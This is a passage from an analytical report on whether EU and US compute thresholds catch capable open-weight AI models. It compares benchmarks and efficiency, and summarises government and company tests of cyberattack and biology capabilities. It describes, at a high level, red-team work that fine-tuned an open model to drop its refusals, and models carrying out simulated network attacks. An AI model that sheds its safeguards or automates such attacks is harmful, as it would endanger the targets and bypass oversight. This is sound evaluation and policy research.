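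DeepSeek's chip-hours are consistent with that figure. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for that generation of hardware.

DeepSeek tested both models, along with two leading closed ones, on the same questions. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
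|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.6 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 51.1 | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 28.4 | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 36.1 | 48.7 | 48.1 | 41.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.1 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

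DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama on 21 of the 22 tests in the full comparison and lost only MMLU, by a tenth of a point. It also beat GPT-4o, which Epoch AI lists as above the European line, on 20 of the 22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than DeepSeek-V3 at science questions and at fixing bugs in real software. DeepSeek ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but it published the tests it lost, and many of its leads over Llama are too large to be explained by small differences in how it ran them.

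The comparison is closer for the base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet been trained for conversation. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, with an error of 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548 for DeepSeek-V3, and better at reading comprehension, with 74.2% against 67.1% on one set of school exams. DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead in mathematics (61.6% against 49.0% on the MATH test) and in writing short programs (65.2% against 54.9%). With a twelfth of the compute, it roughly matched Llama in general language understanding and surpassed it in skills that are easier to improve with carefully chosen data.

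This pair of models is not a good measure of progress over time. An almost twelvefold saving in five months would be a gain of more than 300-fold a year, a rate nobody has seriously proposed. Meta had deliberately kept a standard design, in which every parameter processes every token, and relied on better data and more compute for its gains. Llama 3.1 was therefore probably not the best model anyone could have trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2024. A compute threshold is more likely to cover inefficient developers than efficient ones, even when they release their models in the same year.

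### How DeepSeek-V3 compares with GPT-4

GPT-4 is a better reference point for the European threshold. DeepSeek compared DeepSeek-V3 with the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test in which a later OpenAI model picks the better of two answers to the same request. DeepSeek-V3 won 85.5% of the time, GPT-4o 80.4% and Llama 69.3%. An answer's length or style can sway an AI judge, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide margin over GPT-4 on its own.

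On the usual estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 took 6.4 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The two releases were 21 months apart, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of

6.4^(12/21) ≈ 2.9

This is a lower bound if DeepSeek-V3 is the stronger model, since DeepSeek could then have matched GPT-4 with even less compute. It is very close to the 2.8 that Ho and colleagues estimated from text prediction. Counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, lowers the figure to about 2.2. The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute has a larger effect. The gain would be 1.5 a year if the true total was a third of the estimate, and 5.4 if it was three times the estimate.

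A second estimate does not use GPT-4. In its post on the 2026 model *Kimi K3*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI claims about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, its model from a year earlier. The company is reporting on its own product, but the figure compares two generations from one developer, so differences in skill between companies matter less. Both estimates make a yearly gain of 2 to 3 times more believable than the much higher rates in some forecasts.

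### Open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek-V3 was not the only such model. The table below applies the same rule to later open-weight models, using the parameter and token counts in the developers' reports: *Kimi K2* (2025) from Moonshot, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) from Xiaomi, *GLM-5* (2026) from Zhipu AI, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, is the source for the details of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of V3's size that DeepSeek built by adding reinforcement learning.

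| Model | Year | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute by the rule (FLOP) | Side of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 37 | 14.8, plus reinforcement learning | 3.3 × 10^24, plus reinforcement learning | Below |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 22 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Below, unless it used over 76 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below |
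| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | 15 | 27 | 2.4 × 10^24 | Below |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Too close to call |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 104 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Probably above |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 2026 | 15 | 48, plus later phases | 4.3 × 10^24, plus later phases | Below |
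| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | 42 | 30, plus later phases | 7.6 × 10^24, plus later phases | Probably below |

Kimi K3 is the largest of these models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives it 104 billion active parameters, based on the configuration files Moonshot released. Training a model of that size on 16 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2 was already trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and every 2026 model in the table with a known token count was trained on at least 27 trillion. If K3 was also trained on 27 trillion, its training took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

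DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is only 3% below the threshold, without counting its later training phases. The rule also leaves out attention, which can add several percent. A strict count would therefore probably put V4-Pro above 10^25, but a provider could still report 9.7 × 10^24 in good faith, because the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Three months after its paper on V4, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that a new base model with at most 16 billion active parameters performed on par with V4-Pro's. DeepSeek credits some of the improvement to better selection of training data. A model with 16 billion active parameters would need 104 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than twice the largest total in the table.

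Models clearly below the line had become competitive with recent closed models. Zhipu AI tested GLM-5 on eight sets of reasoning, programming and office tasks, and found it comparable on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and better than Gemini 3 Pro. Results were similar on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. GLM-5 was the highest-ranked open model there for both text and code, and overall about level with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The votes help support Zhipu AI's own results because the company didn't choose the questions. They don't show how often the models answer difficult questions correctly, because most voters can't check those answers.

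DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained with less compute than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek found the model comparable to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tests when it was allowed to reason at length before answering. It was weaker on tests of knowledge and on the most complex tasks that require many steps.

### Distance from the frontier

Developers use different tests from year to year, so comparing models across years requires a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 45 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and, on its *Kimi K2* page, gives Kimi K2 a score of 141. Kimi K2 thus scored about 15 points higher with a seventh of the compute.

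Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, scored close to the 142.3 of o1, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. GPT-5, released a month after K2, scored 150. Epoch AI says the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the 9-point gap between K2 and GPT-5 also corresponds to roughly seven months of progress.

The top score has since risen to 167, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 26 points above Kimi K2, but K2 is no longer the best model below the line. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading closed models by three to six months on reasoning, because it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek was assessing its own model, so the estimate deserves some suspicion, though the company had no reason to exaggerate the gap.

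The most recent comparison uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several tests. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, according to the Artificial Analysis page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. That figure put it ahead of every other open-weight model in the comparison, including the larger Kimi K3 at 44. GLM-5's earlier score of 50 came from an older version of the index, so it doesn't mean GLM-5 was better.

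On this index, the best open models trail the best closed ones by almost 12 points, which is a substantial gap. Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times in 2026, so the gap is hard to convert into months. But it suggests that the lag DeepSeek estimated in June should not be taken as a current figure for all general ability.

The gap also varies a lot by subject. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 23.6 billion active parameters, which would have to be trained on about 71 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold. Its developers found that the model beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of using software tools and two versions on a test of handling banking requests. But it was well behind on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Kimi K3 shows the same pattern despite its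 size. According to a summary of its technical report, *Kimi K3*, it scored 23.4% on CritPt against 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but slightly beat that model at finding obscure information on the web (91.2% against 90.4%).

This fits Hooker's observation that larger models gain most on the rare material in their training data. Open models may also be trained more on the programming and tool-using tasks that customers pay for. Either way, a regulator would think these models were much closer to the frontier if it used tests of office work than if it used tests of research science.

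### The American line

Every open-weight model in the table is below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or almost certainly is. Kimi K3, which would have needed 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, is the strongest open-weight evidence of what that threshold misses. According to the summary of its technical report, K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on most tests and ranked fourth on the version of the Artificial Analysis index current at its release. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that K3 also reached the top of WebDev Arena, where users compare websites built by anonymous models, and that it was the first open model to beat every closed one in a blind test of coding.

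Closed models allow a longer comparison, but only if they are below the line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet very probably is, while GPT-5 could be on either side.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and related figures give these results:

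| Model | Release | Time horizon | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | About 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | About 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | Possibly below 10^26 FLOP |

By METR's measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks 17 times as long as GPT-4 could, with about 1.6 times the compute. GPT-5 could handle tasks 61 times as long. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, but a 20% reduction would still leave GPT-5 at about 49 times GPT-4's task length. If GPT-5 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI achieved this increase with less than five times GPT-4's compute.

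These results undermine Senator Wiener's defence of California's threshold, which relied on tests of the models available in 2024. None of those models could do an hour of skilled software work with any reliability. Within about half a year of his letter, a model that was very probably exempt could do such work half the time. Tests from 2024 are therefore weak evidence about the models a 10^26 threshold exempted in 2025, although a longer time horizon doesn't by itself make a model dangerous.

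### Contaminated tests

The scores would be misleading if the training data contained the test questions or close copies of them (benchmark contamination), because a model could then recall an answer without working it out. DeepSeek warned in its V3 report that optimising for a fixed set of benchmarks could give a misleading impression of a model's abilities. If contamination explained the results, the models below the line would be weaker than they appear, and the estimated efficiency gains would be too high.

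Test questions leaking into the training data don't seem to explain DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama. DeepSeek-V3 led by about 12 percentage points on both LiveCodeBench and LongBench v2, more than its lead on the older GPQA. The LiveCodeBench problems in the comparison dated from August to November 2024, and LongBench v2 came out only a few weeks before DeepSeek-V3, so neither test had much chance of entering its pretraining data. The dates alone don't rule out some overlap with later training.

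*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) offers an independent check for newer models. It introduces a knowledge test with ten possible answers to each question, so guessing scores 10%. The paper tested 42 models, including several leading closed models and Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.9% |
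| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5% |

Qwen3.5 would have needed 98 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold, so it is very probably below it. It scored ten points below the leader but above GPT-5.2. The researchers caution against reading much into small differences in the middle of the ranking, so it is safer to treat Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.2 as roughly equal. The test therefore confirms that a model below the line can compete with a recent closed flagship, though the newest closed models are still ahead.

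### Learning from other models

Another possible explanation is distillation from existing models. The scores would still reflect what the distilled models can do, but they would be weaker evidence of efficient training, because some of the compute behind that ability would have been used to train another model.

DeepSeek openly used distillation for V3. After pretraining, it trained V3 on solutions to mathematics, programming and logic problems from an internal version of R1. To measure how much this helped, DeepSeek trained an older model, V2.5, on the same kind of data. V2.5's score rose from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500, and its answers to the mathematics problems became about twice as long.

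If V3 gained just as much from distillation, it would have scored about 34% on LiveCodeBench and 82% on MATH-500 without it, still above Llama's 28.4% and 73.8%. DeepSeek-V3's base model was also far ahead of Llama's in mathematics before V3 learned from R1, which suggests that distillation was not the main explanation for V3's lead. And R1 was no larger than V3, so distillation did not transfer abilities from a much larger model to a small one.

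Many later developers also train their own specialised models and combine what those models have learned in a single model. DeepSeek did this for V4, with separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, and Moonshot used nine in-house teachers for Kimi K3. Models trained this way can also learn from other developers' models. The web now contains a lot of text written by closed models, and a developer who collects web pages will pick some of it up even without trying to copy anyone.

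If models below the European line owe much of their ability to distillation from larger closed models, they are weaker evidence against the idea that the most advanced capabilities appear above the line first. They would usually trail the leading models, so a regulator could examine those to learn what smaller models would soon be able to do. But distillation would make it harder to contain those capabilities by regulating only the leading models, because under the Commission's guidelines the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. Xiaomi has already used its MiMo-V2.6 models to train a model with only 9 billion parameters.

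### Training after pretraining

Some models that appear to be below the European line may be above it, because the usual rule for estimating training compute leaves out reinforcement learning and other late phases. The omission makes almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3. Post-training, which followed pretraining and the extension to longer documents, took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. Those hours may not include the time R1 spent generating training examples, but R1 would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times V3's pretraining text, to bring the total to 10^25.

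DeepSeek-R1 was also below the 10^25 threshold, though this is less certain. Assuming 8 operations per parameter per token, R1 would have needed about 23 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to cross it, more than the number used in pretraining.

It is harder to tell whether MiMo-V2.6-Pro falls below 10^25 FLOP. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek estimated that V3's pretraining cost $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour, and if Xiaomi got as much computation per dollar, its reinforcement learning used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That would bring the model's total to 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold. But this total leaves out a training phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Xiaomi didn't state how many tokens that phase used. About 3.3 trillion would be enough to bring the total to 10^25.

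Counting these phases would therefore move a few of the largest models across the European line. It wouldn't change the broader finding, because DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the Flash models are too far below that threshold. No model with a known token count comes near the American line.

Reinforcement learning also matters because it adds a lot of ability for the money. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million, passing Pro's starting score. As Heim and Koessler had expected, Flash still scored lower than Pro after both had received this training.

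### Computation at use

Neither threshold counts the computation a reasoning model uses for each answer, which the user or developer can often adjust. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed a larger reasoning allowance to get results close to V4-Pro's. Comparing a new model that reasons at length with an old one that answers immediately will therefore overstate how much more efficient training has become.

This matters less for the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, because DeepSeek limited every model to about 8,000 tokens per answer. V3 may still have benefited from writing longer solutions within that limit, as V2.5 did after learning from R1. The effect is probably larger for the 2026 models. DeepSeek's claim that V4-Flash is comparable to GPT-5.2 applies to the model at its maximum reasoning effort, and the same trained parameters would give a weaker system at a lower setting.

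Longer reasoning takes little compute compared with training. V4-Flash uses about 26 billion operations to generate a token, so a very long answer of a million tokens takes 2.6 × 10^16. About 100 million such answers would use as much compute as the model's pretraining. A regulator therefore needs to test a model below the lines at its highest reasoning setting. DeepSeek found that even at that setting, longer reasoning didn't make up for V4-Flash's gaps in knowledge.

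## What hazard tests found in models below the lines

Government institutes and AI companies have tested models below the American line, and some below the European one, for their ability to automate cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction, two of the dangers that Biden's executive order named. In cybersecurity, such models now reach results that led American companies to restrict their own models four or five months earlier. The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner, and a large trial with beginners is a reason to treat test scores with caution.

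### Cyberattacks

The most direct comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

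V4-Pro's training compute is too close to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to tell whether it is above or below, and GLM-5.2's compute is unconfirmed. If GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5, it would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold and ten times as many to reach the American threshold of 10^26. GLM-5 used 28.5 trillion, so GLM-5.2 is probably below the European threshold and almost certainly below the American one.

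AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of them, while 8 require an expert with more than ten years in the field. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

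AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model carries out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking in its time. V4-Pro must therefore be further behind on long attacks than the headline figure of 4 to 7 months suggests.

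A real company would be harder to attack than these networks, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and a determined attacker would. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. At list prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

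AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Commerce Department, found a longer lag for V4-Pro. CAISI tested it in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap was small in science, where V4-Pro scored 74% on a set of olympiad and research questions and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. It was much larger in cybersecurity, which CAISI tested with 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges that require breaking into a program to find hidden text. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on these, and V4-Pro scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from a sample of the challenges.

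CAISI's comparisons have a political side. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, the Commerce Secretary said the results made clear that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to the benchmarks for V4-Pro before it saw any results, and its findings on GLM-5.2 are close to AISI's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6.

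The table combines CAISI's scores with one from a later joint test with AISI. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working exploits, which are code that lets an attacker use a flaw. The model gets partial credit for each stage it reaches.

| Model | Release | Side of 10^25 | Capture-the-flag | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Too close to call | 32% (estimated) | No score |
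| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Probably below, unconfirmed | 39% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Probably above, unconfirmed | No score | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Compute unknown | 71% | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Compute unknown | 66% | 57% |

The three open-weight models are below the American threshold, or almost certainly are.

CAISI's earlier results suggest that hacking skill can rise quickly without larger pretraining runs. In its comparison of seven models on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in real software, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025 scored 26.7%, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released that November, scored 50.5%. Both were built on base models that each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a third of the European threshold. They still trailed Claude Opus 4, which scored 66.7%. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, Kimi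 K2 Thinking scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, though it is probably above the European line. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a test attack called "The Last Ones" and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

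Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test, three points more than in CAISI's own report, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

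### GLM-5.3

An open-weight model passed this hurdle within weeks. Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected defenders in April because the model could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every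 time. Researchers using GLM-5.3 also found exploitable flaws in a browser, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in software for network devices. Finding and exploiting flaws in such a range of targets is close to what the executive order described.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu AI, so its warnings about an open rival deserve some caution. Independent testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for an open-weight model, but they don't agree that it had caught up with the frontier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

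The security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 attacks with several dependent stages. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the model completed 3 at least once, a record for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests, while leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate rounds.

Irregular also examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws in open-source programs, and found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of them. The model may therefore have recalled some of these flaws rather than discovered them, and it might do worse on private software that was never in its training data. An attacker could still use a recalled flaw against anyone who hasn't fixed it.

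How Zhipu AI got this improvement is a problem for compute thresholds. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that the company credits all the gains to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. European law counts the compute used in such later phases, but the amount is unconfirmed. If the base model took as much compute as GLM-5's, Zhipu AI could have added about 10 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, at 8 operations per parameter per token, before reaching 10^25 FLOP. Under a 10^26 threshold, the extra training would not change the model's legal position.

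### Help with biological weapons

OpenAI published the most thorough worst-case test of a model well below the European line of 10^25 FLOP. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could turn it into. The model has about 5 billion active parameters, so it would have needed over 300 trillion training tokens to reach the line.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used training to cut an open-weight model's refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in biology, its level for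 models that give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach High. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but it brought in SecureBio and published the scores.

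Wallace and colleagues also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 without modifying those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. They acknowledge that if each developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps can take open-weight models to High without any single release looking like the cause.

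There is less public evidence on the biological abilities of open-weight models from 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. But the test scored only compliance and detail, not accuracy, so it is evidence of weak safeguards rather than dangerous knowledge. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models. That is consistent with the cyber results, but it doesn't establish how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

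### A trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials and no instructor, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

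The main measure, set in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than this suggests, because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, even where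 they did not finish. The results are consistent with a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely for those models and users.

The models had done well on biology benchmarks, which is why the researchers chose them. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why those scores did not carry over to participants' lab work. Experts write the benchmark questions and know which details to include, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

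This gap matters less in cybersecurity, because the model carries out the attack itself and testers can see whether it works. A biology benchmark usually measures advice that a person would still have to follow. A high biology score for gpt-oss or GLM-5.2 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that an untrained person could make a pathogen with the model's help.

The trial is only indirect evidence about the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because none of the models was open-weight and those with published compute estimates were above the threshold. Models below it scored no better on biology tests that summer, so they would probably not have helped participants more. The trial is more direct evidence about the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because participants could use GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's central estimates put it and every other OpenAI model with an estimate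 at that time below 10^26.

The result will not stay valid for long. By 2026, models below the European line had outscored several of the trial's models on general tests, and users are getting better at working with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because a skilled user or better software could get more out of the same model. But they also made the participants' job easier than a real attacker's by providing a working laboratory and dividing the process into separate tasks.

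### Biological models above 10^23

Three well-known models are above the order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on genes and proteins:

| Model | Developer and date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap, July 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale, June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute, February 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

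The figure for ESM3 comes from its developer. The other two are calculated by the usual rule, from 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens for xTrimoPGLM, and 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens for Evo 2. Epoch AI also put xTrimoPGLM at six times the special threshold in a January 2024 analysis. All three models are far below both general thresholds, so only the special threshold would have covered them.

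Of the three models, only ESM3 came out while the order was in force. BioMap, a Chinese company, described its model three months before Biden signed the order, and the Arc Institute released Evo 2 a month after Trump revoked it.

A biological model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is not necessarily dangerous. ESM3, for example, is a protein model, and most scientific uses of such models are harmless. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, so the model predicted their sequences poorly. Because Evo 2 is open-weight, someone with the missing data could train it further, so this protection is not permanent.

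A model below the threshold may still be hazardous. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. The original Evo, one of those models, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual rule, that took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, around an eighth of the order's 10^23 threshold. The viruses posed no danger to people, and the work required expert judgement and a laboratory. The result still suggests that the threshold was a poor guide to which biological models could do something new.

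### When developers restricted their own models

Developers' own precautions can also show when the hazards appeared. A company that puts stricter safeguards on a model has concluded that the model may be dangerous without them, usually based on more information than outsiders have.

| Hazard | Precaution | Open-weight model with similar results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025; OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | None in a direct public comparison | Unknown |
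| Cyber | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on AISI's narrow tasks | 4 months |
| Cyber | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026, on ExploitBench | 4 months |

Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards with Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. Both companies acted as a precaution, without claiming to have proved that their models were dangerous. Participants in Hong's trial could use Opus 4 without its biological filters, and the trial found no clear sign of the feared effect.

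These first precautions raise doubts about the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Opus 4's training compute could be above or below it. ChatGPT agent's is unknown but was probably below it, like that of OpenAI's other models at the time. If so, a rule set at 10^26 would have exempted a model that its own developer treated as a possible aid to biological attacks.

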